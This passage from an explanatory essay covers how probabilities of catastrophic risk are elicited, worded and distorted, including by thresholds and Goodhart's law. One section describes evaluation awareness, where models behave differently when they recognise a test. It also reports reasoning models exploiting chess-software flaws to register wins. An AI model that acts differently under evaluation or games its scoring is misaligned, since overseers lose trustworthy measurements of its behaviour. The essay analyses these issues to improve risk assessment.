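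We can't tell what caused the drop, because several things changed together. The answer format changed from a percentage to odds. As a percentage, 1 in 15 million is 0.0000067%, which few people would think of writing. The examples were also new, and they may have taught people how unlikely some events are, or just suggested which answers were reasonable. People were also answering for the second time, and some may have taken the repetition as a hint that their first answer was wrong. To separate the effects of the format and the examples, FRI would need four groups, one for each combination of percentages or odds, with or without examples.

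In another survey, Karger's team removed the lowest probabilities from the list of examples. Several people then chose the lowest one left. Karger notes that they may be badly calibrated or may just mean that the risk is very low. In the second case, they are ranking extinction below the other events on the list without estimating its probability.

The second set of answers isn't obviously more accurate than the first. A risk of 1 in 15 million over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 is about 1 in 1.2 billion a year. At that rate, humanity would survive for more than a billion years on average, while a typical mammal species lasts about a million.

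### Experiments on small probabilities

In earlier experiments, reported in *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*, Persoskie and Downs (2015) asked people to estimate the chance of unlikely hazards on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The scale strongly affected the estimates, and showing people the probabilities of other risks for comparison did not weaken this effect. The comparisons did, however, reduce gross overestimates of rare events.

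The format of a probability also affects how risky it sounds. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally regard a "5% chance" as less risky than "1 in 20 people", and "1 in 20" as less risky than the same frequency with a larger first number, such as "5 in 100". Savadori and Pighin (2025), in *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication*, describe the opposite of this second effect, in which people think "1 in 50" is more likely than "20 in 1,000". They ran ten preregistered experiments to explain it, and favour the explanation that "1 in X" makes examples easier to think of. People did rate recalling examples as easier in that format, but they weren't any faster at it.

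If "1 in 1,000" does sound larger than "0.1%", that could explain part of the drop in FRI's survey. Someone who wanted to say that extinction is extremely unlikely would have to pick a larger X in "1 in X" before the answer sounded small enough. But this effect alone seems very unlikely to have produced a 750,000-fold drop.

Researchers can test which format gives more accurate answers by asking people about the chance of being killed by lightning or a falling fridge and comparing their answers with official statistics. Estimates of extinction can't be checked this way. In September 2024 Karger described a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, that used this method. After a few hundred participants, some formats appeared to produce more accurate estimates of low probabilities than others, though Karger did not know whether this would hold up. Applying the result to extinction would also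 require assuming that the best format for risks like lightning is the best for extinction.

### Whether experts would show the same effect

When Karger gave the interview, FRI had not yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that a much smaller effect could still be huge. Even a thousandfold reduction would lower the experts' 3% to about 1 in 33,000.

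The tournament's results give some reason to trust the superforecasters here. They put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million, so they were able to give tiny numbers even when asked for percentages. Their 0.38% for 2100 is 3,800 times higher, which looks like a real judgement that the later period is more dangerous.

The background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5%. The AI experts' median first estimate was 6%, so they may have stayed close to a number they had just read. But the superforecasters had the same material and began at 0.5%, so the list did not determine everyone's answer.

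Being fluent with numbers in one field doesn't guarantee fluency in another, either. Karger recalled an interview in which a *New York Times* journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, about the chance that AI would cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist and put the chance at about 15%.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and her colleagues have surveyed AI researchers several times, and the wording of the questions affected the answers from the first survey. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), they asked some researchers for the year by which an AI milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. They asked others for the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. Someone who thinks a milestone has a 50% chance of happening within 25 years should say so on either form. Yet the two forms got different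 answers for every prediction in the survey. Grace's team averaged them, which is a reasonable way to get a single curve but doesn't show which form is closer to what researchers believe.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey with 2,778 respondents. The survey included three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

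| What the question asked about | Median | Mean | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing it | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

Loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment. Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control therefore can't be more probable than extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general, but its median estimate is twice as high. Different people answered each version, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. A likely explanation is that mentioning a specific route to disaster makes the disaster easier to imagine. The medians probably exaggerate the effect, because people tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move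 the median from 5% to 10%. The means differ by only about a fifth.

The 100-year limit made little difference to the estimates. If the researchers took the limit into account, they think nearly all the danger falls within those 100 years. But they may have hardly noticed it, since few people have separate estimates for the next hundred years and for all time.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the first version of the question to people attending a Harvard talk by Soares on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. The 89 people who completed both surveys gave a median of 40–60% before the talk and 60–80% after it. Both figures are far above the researchers' 5%, but Kestin and Soares had changed the question. They told people to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", and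 had them choose from seven ranges instead of giving their own number. They list both changes among the possible reasons for the gap, along with the passage of more than two years and an audience that had chosen to attend. The before-and-after comparison is more reliable because the same people answered the same question twice, though some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

The lowest range was "Under 5% (very unlikely or impossible)". Someone who thinks the risk is 4% and someone who thinks it is one in a billion would both have chosen it, and the analysis would have treated both answers as 2.5%.

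### Lost conditions and mixed events

Kestin and Soares state their added assumption clearly, but a headline could easily leave it out. A news report made the opposite change to Evan Hubinger's 10% by adding a condition. A more recent forecast, in FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), also depends on a condition. The median expert's year for the arrival of AGI is 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, but the median expert gave only an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by then that AGI exists.

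Suppose one person held both of these median views. They would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. If the other half of the 80% were spread evenly over the second half of the century, the chance would reach 50% in about 2062. On that assumption, a reader who hears "experts expect AGI by 2050" gets a date about twelve years too early. The reader also doesn't learn that FRI's definition is demanding and requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

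Adding a condition to a question can change estimates of risk by much more. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters more than quadrupled their probability of extinction from AI when FRI told them to assume that AGI or a similarly transformative technology would arrive by 2070.

An average of "p(doom)" can combine answers about different events, as well as answers that assume different conditions. Suppose three people all hold the views in the earlier example, with 2% for extinction, 10% for disempowerment and 15% for at least a million deaths. If a pollster asks for their p(doom) and each has a different event in mind, the pollster will report an average of 9% and wide disagreement, even though all three agree on the probability of each event and none of them gives 9% for any of them. If a poll the next year reached more people who take "doom" to mean extinction, the average would fall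 even if nobody's beliefs had changed.

Leaving the date ambiguous can be even worse. In a later FRI project, Karger and his colleagues brought together 22 people who were either very worried about AI risk or sceptical of it. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. FRI also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including extinction and the loss of at least half the population together with a large drop in wellbeing. The worried group put the risk of these at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. A sceptic asked for a p(doom), with no event or date specified, could therefore honestly answer 0.1% or 30%.

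### What "unlikely" means to different readers

Words avoid some of these problems with numbers, but people differ widely in how they read the same phrase. In 1951 the office that wrote the CIA's main estimates warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the office, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what the phrase meant. Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him what odds they had in mind. The lowest odds they gave were 20 to 80, and the highest were 80 to 20.

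Kent proposed giving probability phrases fixed numerical meanings, such as 7%, give or take about 5 points, for "almost certainly not". Several organisations have since adopted similar scales, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the US intelligence community, whose current scale is in directive ICD 203. The scales differ from each other and from the labels that Kestin and Soares gave their audience.

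| Phrase | IPCC | US intelligence | Kestin and Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% | Under 5% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | 5–20% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% | 80–95% |

A 15% risk is "unlikely" to a climate scientist and "very unlikely" to an intelligence analyst.

Readers may not use a published scale. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, gave sentences from IPCC reports to people in 24 countries. People generally read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they took "very unlikely" to mean something more probable than it should. They interpreted the phrases more accurately when the sentence included the numerical range next to the words. Adding the range is easy, and it helps readers who will never look up a scale in an appendix.

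### Developers' ratings in words

When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", readers learned the direction of the change but not its size. If "very low" meant one in a million and "low" meant one in a hundred thousand, the company's estimate rose by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. If the words meant 1% and 5%, it rose by four points. The direction is informative only if both ratings describe the same event. Anthropic's February rating of "very low but not negligible", for example, described the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, while the August rating covered the company's most capable systems, so a reader can't simply compare the two.

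Borrowing an existing scale would not help much. "Very unlikely", a phrase from Anthropic's August argument, could mean up to 10% on the IPCC's scale and up to 20% on the intelligence community's. The lowest categories, "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) on the IPCC's scale and "almost no chance" (1–5%) on the intelligence community's, are also too wide for catastrophes. A 1% chance of human extinction means 80 million expected deaths, yet on the IPCC's scale it falls in the same category as a one-in-a-billion chance. These scales were made for questions such as whether a country will be invaded or a region will have more droughts, where the difference between 0.1% and 0.0001% seldom matters.

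OpenAI's wording for GPT-6 Astra conveys even less about probability. On 7 August 2026, the company said it "cannot rule out" that the model, which it had not yet released, had reached Critical, the highest level in its safety framework, for cybersecurity. That phrase is true whether the chance is 1% or 99%. On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra had reached the level. The August statement was not false, but readers who took it to mean a remote possibility were mistaken. The level also describes what a model can do, so even a 99% chance that Astra had reached it would not have been a 99% chance of harm.

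The phrase did suit its purpose in one respect. If a company has decided to take precautions unless its tests exclude a dangerous capability, it mainly needs to report whether the tests exclude it. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls without needing an estimate between 1% and 99%.

Kent's opponents in the CIA made a more general case for words. He called them "poets" because they thought an analyst could convey only a rough impression, and that giving odds would suggest more precision than that. They had a point, because if Anthropic wrote "0.3%" when its evidence could not distinguish 0.01% from 5%, many readers would take the figure for a measurement. Gold makes this complaint about Hubinger's 10%. A word at least sounds like a judgement. It also means the estimator doesn't have to invent a number under pressure, as some of the people who told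 FRI that the chance of extinction was 5% may have done.

A numerical range can also avoid false precision. "Between 0.01% and 5%" is as modest as "low", but specific enough for a reader to disagree with. Vague words can also discard information that forecasters have. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded hundreds of thousands of geopolitical forecasts to the categories that intelligence analysts use. The rounded forecasts were less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. This is good evidence for using numbers on questions like whether a government will fall within a year, but little evidence on whether anyone can tell a 1-in-10,000 risk from a 1-in-a-million one. For risks that small, people who prefer words may still be right to object to single figures.

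## What happens to an estimate once a decision depends on it

The people who answered FRI's surveys had little to gain from a high or low number, but a company has a lot to gain from a low one if it may sell a product only when the estimated risk is below a certain level. That level is called a risk threshold, and a rule or policy requires action when the risk is above it. Thresholds can make estimates misleading even when everyone involved is honest.

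*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four reasons why a measure may stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. Here the measure is the estimated risk, and the goal is a low true risk.

| Variant | Why the measure stops tracking the goal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the best score also selects for lucky errors | A company builds the design with the lowest estimated risk |
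| Extremal | Extreme scores occur in conditions where the usual relationship no longer holds | A safety test that worked for ordinary models fails for the model with the best score |
| Causal | The person relying on the measure intervenes in a way that breaks its link with the goal | An agency narrows its definition of an accident |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the measure | A company picks the method that puts it in a lower risk class |

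### Honest errors and the lowest estimate

Suppose a company has ten designs for a system, each with a true risk of 10⁻⁴ a year, and an analyst estimates each design's risk separately. The analyst's errors are independent and, on a log scale, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³.

If a regulator requires an estimate below 10⁻⁵, a design passes when its estimate is more than one standard deviation too low, which has a probability of about 16%. The chance that at least one of the ten passes is

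1 − (1 − 0.159)¹⁰ ≈ 82%.

The lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. Since 10^1.54 is about 35, the lowest estimate is typically about 35 times too low, or roughly 3 in a million. The company would naturally choose the design with that estimate and report the figure without lying.

Choosing by estimated risk can still be sensible if the designs differ in true risk. Suppose these risks also vary around 10⁻⁴ by one order of magnitude. The lowest of the ten estimates is then typically 150 times lower than 10⁻⁴, while the true risk of that design is about 12 times lower. The company has picked a safer design than it would have at random, but the estimate is still about 12 times too low.

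Manheim and Garrabrant write that this effect "cannot be avoided" with any inexact measure. An analyst who knows how much the true risks and the errors vary can still correct for it. When the two vary equally, as in the second example, the correction moves each estimate halfway back towards 10⁻⁴ on the log scale, so that 10⁻⁶ becomes 10⁻⁵. For rare catastrophes nobody knows either figure, so the size of the correction is partly a guess. A regulator who sees only the winning design also needs to know how many others the company assessed. With thirty designs instead of ten, the chance that at least one passes rises to over 99%.

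### When a stricter threshold makes things worse

Extremal failure can occur because a measure works only within a certain range. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds the speeds they were designed for. Someone who has worked out how measured wind speed relates to damage on ordinary days will underestimate the damage in a storm. A simplified formula can fail in the same way if it leaves out terms that are small in ordinary cases and large in extreme ones.

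How badly choosing options by their scores turns out depends on the tails of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, model the measure as the goal plus a random error and ask whether the two are still correlated among the options with the best scores. If the goal and the error both follow normal distributions, the correlation falls towards zero, but extremely slowly, so choosing better scores keeps helping. If the goal is instead uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the errors are exponentially distributed, which gives them heavier tails, the expected value of the goal stops improving at some point, however much further the measure rises. If the errors for this goal follow a power law, whose tails are heavier still, the correlation becomes negative, and choosing a better score leads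 to a worse result.

The same can happen with risk estimates if analysts occasionally make very large mistakes. Suppose analysts assess 1,000 designs and get 990 right. Of those 990, 100 have a risk of about 10⁻⁶, and the rest have risks above 10⁻⁵. For the other ten designs, the analysts miss the main route to disaster and report 10⁻⁹ when the true risk is 10⁻³. If the threshold is 10⁻⁵, 110 designs pass, and 100 of them have true risks below it. If the threshold is 10⁻⁸, only the ten misjudged designs pass, and the average true risk of the approved designs is about eleven times what it was under the looser threshold.

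El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when errors follow a power law and the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49% of options is counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The theorem behind these figures applies when errors are very small, which they are not at a correlation of 0.9, so the 49% figure is at best a rough guide.

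Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, apply these results to training general-purpose AI. They argue that nobody can tell in advance where further optimisation starts to do harm, because measuring the tails of the error would require an exact mathematical statement of what developers want. They consider the harmful case a plausible default because errors can grow in any of the many respects that the training objective leaves out. This is a reason for caution but doesn't establish how heavy the tails are. The same difficulty applies to catastrophic risks, since an analyst would have to know many true risks to find out how often estimates are wrong by a factor of a thousand.

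### Fewer reports or fewer hazards

An intervention can also directly break the link between measure and goal. If someone uses measured wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, building a large number of them may change the wind. This can happen even if the person understood the original relationship perfectly.

Counts of safety incidents are vulnerable to Goodhart's law because a hazard is counted only if it causes an incident and someone reports it. Suppose a laboratory has 100 dangerous incidents a year, staff report half of them, and the director wants fewer than 30 reports. Better equipment might halve the number of incidents and bring the reports down to 25. A longer reporting form could also bring them down to 25 if it made half the staff who would have reported an incident give up, but there would still be 100 incidents. The laboratory would also learn about fewer of its hazards,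 so it would have less chance of fixing them. Auditing a random sample of working days could show whether incidents had fallen or only reports had.

Interventions often change both the measure and the goal, but by different amounts. In another of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills, and their scores on two tests become less closely related. Similarly, a developer who trains a model to refuse the requests in a safety test may make it safer in general, or may mostly teach it to recognise requests worded that way. The test result alone doesn't show how much of each occurred.

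The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, described two definitions of failure for the shuttle's engines in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. The US aviation regulator counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure. Some people at NASA proposed to count only a completely fractured blade, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. They argued that cracks grow slowly enough for inspectors to find them before the blade breaks. Feynman accepted that this might be true, but he questioned how well anyone knew that it always was. The new definition would have reduced an estimate based on the number of past failures to zero, although the engines were the same.

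### Risk hacking under the EU AI Act

In the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, the person who distorts the measure has different aims from the person who uses it. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly legendary story in which British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. The reward gave people a reason to produce dead cobras, whether or not this reduced the number of live ones. Similarly, a rule that rewards low risk estimates gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

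Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists uses of AI that count as high-risk by default, such as helping judges interpret the law. Providers of these systems must meet extra requirements, including risk management. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the provider makes that assessment itself. Gasiola and colleagues say this creates an opportunity for risk hacking. A provider could choose a favourable event or report the lower end of a confidence interval. If it tried ten defensible methods whose errors resembled those in the ten-designs example, it would have an 82% chance of finding one that estimated a risk of 10⁻⁴ as below 10⁻⁵.

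A provider could also get a low estimate by collecting little data. If it takes the observed frequency as the probability, it assigns a probability of zero to any harm it has never observed. Suppose a system harms someone once in every 1,000 uses on average. A provider that checks 100 uses has a 90% chance of finding no harm and reporting zero. If it checks 5,000, that chance is below 1%, so a provider that wants to report zero does better by testing less.

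Requiring the upper end of the confidence interval instead would reverse this incentive, because the provider would have to collect more data to support a lower figure. By the rule of three, 100 harmless uses give an upper bound of about 3%, and 3,000 give about 0.1%.

A low frequency probably would not be enough to exempt a system, however. The European Commission's *Article 6* text exempts a system that meets any of four conditions, all of which concern its intended function, such as performing only a narrow procedural task or improving the result of work that a person has already completed. A system that profiles people is always high-risk. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), the Commission appears to regard the four conditions as exhaustive and wants providers to interpret them narrowly. Gasiola and colleagues treat them as indications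 that a system poses no significant risk. If the Commission's reading prevails, a provider that wants to avoid the high-risk class has more reason to manipulate its description of the system's purpose than its estimate of the probability of harm. Estimates would still matter for systems in the high-risk class, whose providers must judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The European Commission has anticipated some of this. Under its non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't escape the high-risk class by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them elsewhere. The provider must also document its assessment. According to the Commission's *Article 80* summary, national authorities can re-examine a system and reclassify it. Under the wording in myctrl.tools' *Article 80.7*, a provider can be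 fined if it misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the requirements, so authorities may have to prove intent before imposing a fine.

Outsiders will have less information than the authorities. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the AI Omnibus. The Commission had wanted to drop the duty to register exempted systems in a public database, but the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that the duty survived with simpler information requirements. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects that the reduced information will make it hard for civil society to track these systems.

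The rules for Annex III systems won't apply until 2 December 2027, so there is no enforcement record yet. Gasiola and colleagues cite no documented case of a provider gaming the exemption. They show that providers have an incentive and some freedom to do it, but not how many would.

### A system that recognises the test

An AI model can also distort a measurement, because it may behave differently when it appears to be in a test. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run.

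A model's awareness that it is being tested affects a risk estimate only if it changes what the model does. Suppose a model exceeds its instructions in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and in none of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 2% of tests, testers would measure a rate of 9.8%, and if that share rises to 20.6%, they would measure 7.9%. The measured rate falls by about a fifth while the rate in real use stays at 10%.

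An error of that size is small next to the uncertainties in most estimates of catastrophic risk. The error would be much larger if the model recognised tests mainly in the situations where it would otherwise have misbehaved. Tests for sabotage or weapons development may be especially easy to recognise, because few ordinary users create such situations. A model that recognised every such test could pass them all, and running more tests would not reveal the problem. The error could also go the other way, as it may have in AISI's simulations with GPT-6 Astra.

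AI models have also exploited the way a task is scored. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers told reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, to win against a chess program. Once they seemed unable to win legally, the models often used flaws in the software to register a win. This is direct evidence that a model can satisfy a measure without doing what it was meant to track. It doesn't show that models do the same in safety tests, where a good score usually requires them not to do something.

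### The Shuttle estimates

Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

The best data came from Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25. That total included the early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature rockets. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Each shuttle used two such rockets, which roughly doubled the risk per flight. NASA officials disputed the reference class, objecting that Ullian's figures came from uncrewed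 rockets. They wrote that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

The engineers disagreed about the risk of mission failure from the main engines. Those at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, estimated 1 in 10,000, and those at NASA's Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. NASA's management again claimed 1 in 100,000.

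The shuttles flew 135 missions between 1981 and 2011. Two missions, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, ended in the loss of the shuttle and its crew, a rate of about 1 in 68. If the risk per flight had been 1 in 100, the chance of at least two losses would have been about 39%. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000, that chance would have been about one in a million.

This comparison is slightly unfair to the managers, because it was the Challenger disaster that led people to examine their figure. But the 110 flights after Challenger are enough to discredit the figure. One of those flights ended in a loss, even though NASA had redesigned parts of the shuttle in the meantime. The probability of at least one loss in 110 flights was about 0.1% at the managers' rate and 67% at the engineers'.

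### Evidence of gaming

The managers' figure was badly wrong, but that doesn't prove that they were gaming it. Feynman suggested that they may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success to protect the agency's funding. Or they may have "sincerely believed it to be true" (quoted in Laboratorium, 2003), which he thought would have meant an almost incredible lack of communication with their engineers.

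The history of the engine's turbine blades is stronger evidence that the need to fly influenced the safety criteria. The original rule allowed an engine to run for a certain time only if two sample engines had each run twice as long without failure. NASA later applied the rule to separate components, and then limited some turbine blades to 1,375 seconds at full power. Inspectors had already found a crack after that much running, so there was no longer a safety factor of two. About two-thirds of the blade sets tested for longer had cracks. Feynman noted that it was important to keep the limit high because Challenger was due to fly with an engine very close to it.

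Here the criterion became looser after the results were in, and meeting the schedule required a looser one. An honest error would have been less likely to fit the schedule so well. Even so, Feynman wrote that "we have fooled ourselves", which suggests self-deception at least as much as a plan to mislead others. To prove deliberate gaming, an investigator would need more evidence, such as a record that managers asked for a particular number or discarded higher estimates.

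A wrong estimate from an interested party is weak evidence of dishonesty. In the ten-designs example, everyone was honest, and a design still passed 82% of the time although its true risk was ten times the limit. METR criticized the argument in Anthropic's February report, not the company's motives. It would be more suspicious if many companies' estimates fell just below a threshold, but even that could have an innocent explanation, because engineers might improve each design until it passed and then stop.

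### Remedies

A regulator can limit the choice of methods by fixing the event, the exposure unit and the method before anyone sees the results. The benefit can be large. The table uses the same random errors as the ten-designs example and assumes that different methods have independent errors.

| Rule for passing a threshold of 10⁻⁵ | True risk 10⁻⁴ (should fail) | True risk 10⁻⁶ (should pass) |
|---|---|---|
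| Estimate from one method, fixed in advance | 16% pass | 84% pass |
| Lowest estimate from ten methods | 82% pass | over 99.9% pass |
| Estimates from three methods, any one below the threshold | 40% pass | 99.6% pass |
| Estimates from three methods, all below the threshold | 0.4% pass | 60% pass |

Holding the method fixed doesn't help when a company assesses many designs and submits the best. If it assesses ten designs by the same method, there is still an 82% chance that at least one will pass. A fresh estimate of the chosen design helps because the luck that made its first estimate low is unlikely to recur. If the regulator also requires this second estimate to pass, the chance of approval falls from 82% to about 13%.

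Definitions fixed in advance can also become outdated. Anthropic's most concrete tests stopped capturing increases in capability in its newest model, and it would have been unreasonable to keep relying on them just because the company had promised to. A reasonable compromise is to let estimators change a definition but require them to report results under both the old and the new one. If NASA had reported blade failures this way, readers would have seen a count of zero fractures next to a long list of cracks.

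Independent assessors have less reason to want a low number. The Shuttle case supports using them, since Ullian and the outside consultant came much closer to the eventual record than management did. But an assessor whom the company selects and pays may hope for more work, and a company that can consult ten assessors and publish the most favourable report is back at 82%. It would be better if the regulator chose the assessor, or if the company committed to publishing before it knew the result. Independence also does little to correct mistakes that everyone in a field shares.

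Undisclosed tests prevent a developer from training a model on the questions it will face. They work less well against evaluation awareness, because a model may recognise that it is being tested even if it has never seen the test. They also become less reliable with repeated use. If a developer submits ten versions of a model to the same secret test and releases the one with the best score, some of that score is luck, and the developer gradually learns from repeated results what scores well. Outsiders also can't check whether an undisclosed test measures the right event. Testers can partly address this by publishing old tests once they have replaced them.

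Gasiola and colleagues recommend using several measures as a remedy, in the form of estimates under multiple interpretations of probability. As the table shows, this helps if the regulator sees all the estimates but makes things worse if the provider may choose among them. Requiring every estimate to pass rejects 40% of the designs that are ten times safer than the limit, which may be too many if the product is useful. Using several methods also helps less if they share a mistake, just as several safety arguments help less if they share an assumption.

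Manheim and Garrabrant note that using several measures leads to similar dynamics to using one. A company can try to lower three numbers as it would one, though lowering all three without reducing the hazard is usually harder. Regulators could also make the limit stricter. They would have to lower it from 10⁻⁵ to about 3 × 10⁻⁷ to keep the chance of approving any of the ten designs below 5%. That calculation assumes normally distributed errors. If analysts sometimes miss the main route to disaster, most of the designs that meet such a strict limit may be ones they got wrong.

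## How to state an estimate so that others can check it

To fix the event, the exposure unit and the method before anyone sees the results, a regulator needs a standard way to write them down. Kaplan and Garrick (1981) supplied the basis for one in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, which argues that someone who asks about a risk wants to know what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be.

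Each set of answers is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it would do. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}.

Kaplan and Garrick prefer to express risk as a curve that gives, for every level of damage, the probability of at least that much damage. They reject the common definition of risk as probability times consequence because this product, the expected harm, can be the same for a likely small accident and an unlikely disaster.

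In a later talk, *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) advised analysts to begin by describing clearly how the system is supposed to work. He also filled in one row as an example. The scenario is a fire or explosion, the likelihood is 0.01%, and the consequences are $100,000 of damage, two injuries, environmental problems and a loss of reputation. The example doesn't specify whether 0.01% is the chance per year or over the life of the plant, so the three questions need some additions.

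Critics of a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety objected that any list of scenarios is incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick reply that analysts can add a category for everything not on the list and give it a probability too. There is always some evidence about this category, because anything that had already happened would be on the list. That evidence is of some use for a type of reactor with a long record, but of very little use for an AI model that came out last week. A triplet also includes a level of damage, and analysts can't tell from a record without surprises how bad the first surprise would be.

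### A template for one estimate

The table below restates the vague claim "the risk of our coding agent causing a serious cyber incident is very low" with the missing details added. The agent, the evidence and all the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Field | What the developer could write |
|---|---|
| System and safeguards | Version 3 of the agent, with a filter that blocks attacks on outside computers |
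| Event and severity | Without anyone asking it to, the agent breaks into another organisation's computers and causes at least $1 million of damage |
| Exposure unit | The whole deployment for a year (about 50 million sessions), not a single session |
| Time span | 1 January to 31 December 2027 |
| Conditions | The filter stays on and nobody steals the model |
| Total or marginal risk | Total risk from the agent, with nothing subtracted for the older version it replaces |
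| Reference class or model | Sessions × attempts per session × share of attempts the filter misses × share of break-ins that do $1 million of damage |
| Evidence | 4 attempts in 2 million monitored sessions; the filter missed 3 of 3,000 simulated attempts; security staff judge that 1 break-in in 50 would do that much damage |
| Uncertainty | Best estimate 0.2%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 2% |
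| What would change the estimate | Any confirmed break-in, or a new test in which the filter misses more than 1 attempt in 500 |

A reader can repeat the calculation:

50 million × (4 / 2 million) × (3 / 3,000) × (1 / 50) = 0.002.

The developer expects 0.002 such incidents in the year, so the chance of at least one is at most 0.2%.

Readers can now dispute a particular number instead of the word "low". The share of break-ins that do serious damage is a judgement, and a reader who thinks it is 1 in 5 would estimate the risk at 2%. The conditions matter even more. With the filter off, the same figures give an average of two damaging incidents a year, or about an 86% chance of at least one if incidents are independent. A 1% chance that the filter is off all year would therefore add almost 0.9 percentage points to the risk, more than four times the figure in the table.

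The range should also allow for mistakes in the argument itself, such as a factor that the formula leaves out.

### From a benchmark score to a loss in dollars

The invented example needed only four factors. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes six steps for building larger models of this kind. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies these steps to criminals and governments that use AI for cyberattacks.

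The analysts began with 560 possible scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack. That was far too many to model, so they picked nine with the help of security experts.

Next, they split each scenario into four factors, which multiply to give the expected loss in a year:

expected loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

The probability of success is itself a product of the probabilities of several steps, each conditional on the one before. In one ransomware scenario, criminals lock a company's files and demand money. Without AI, a gang already inside the network has a 70% chance of gaining higher access rights, then a 65% chance of reaching other machines, an 80% chance of locking the files and about a 30% chance of receiving a ransom. The probabilities of those four steps alone multiply to about 11%.

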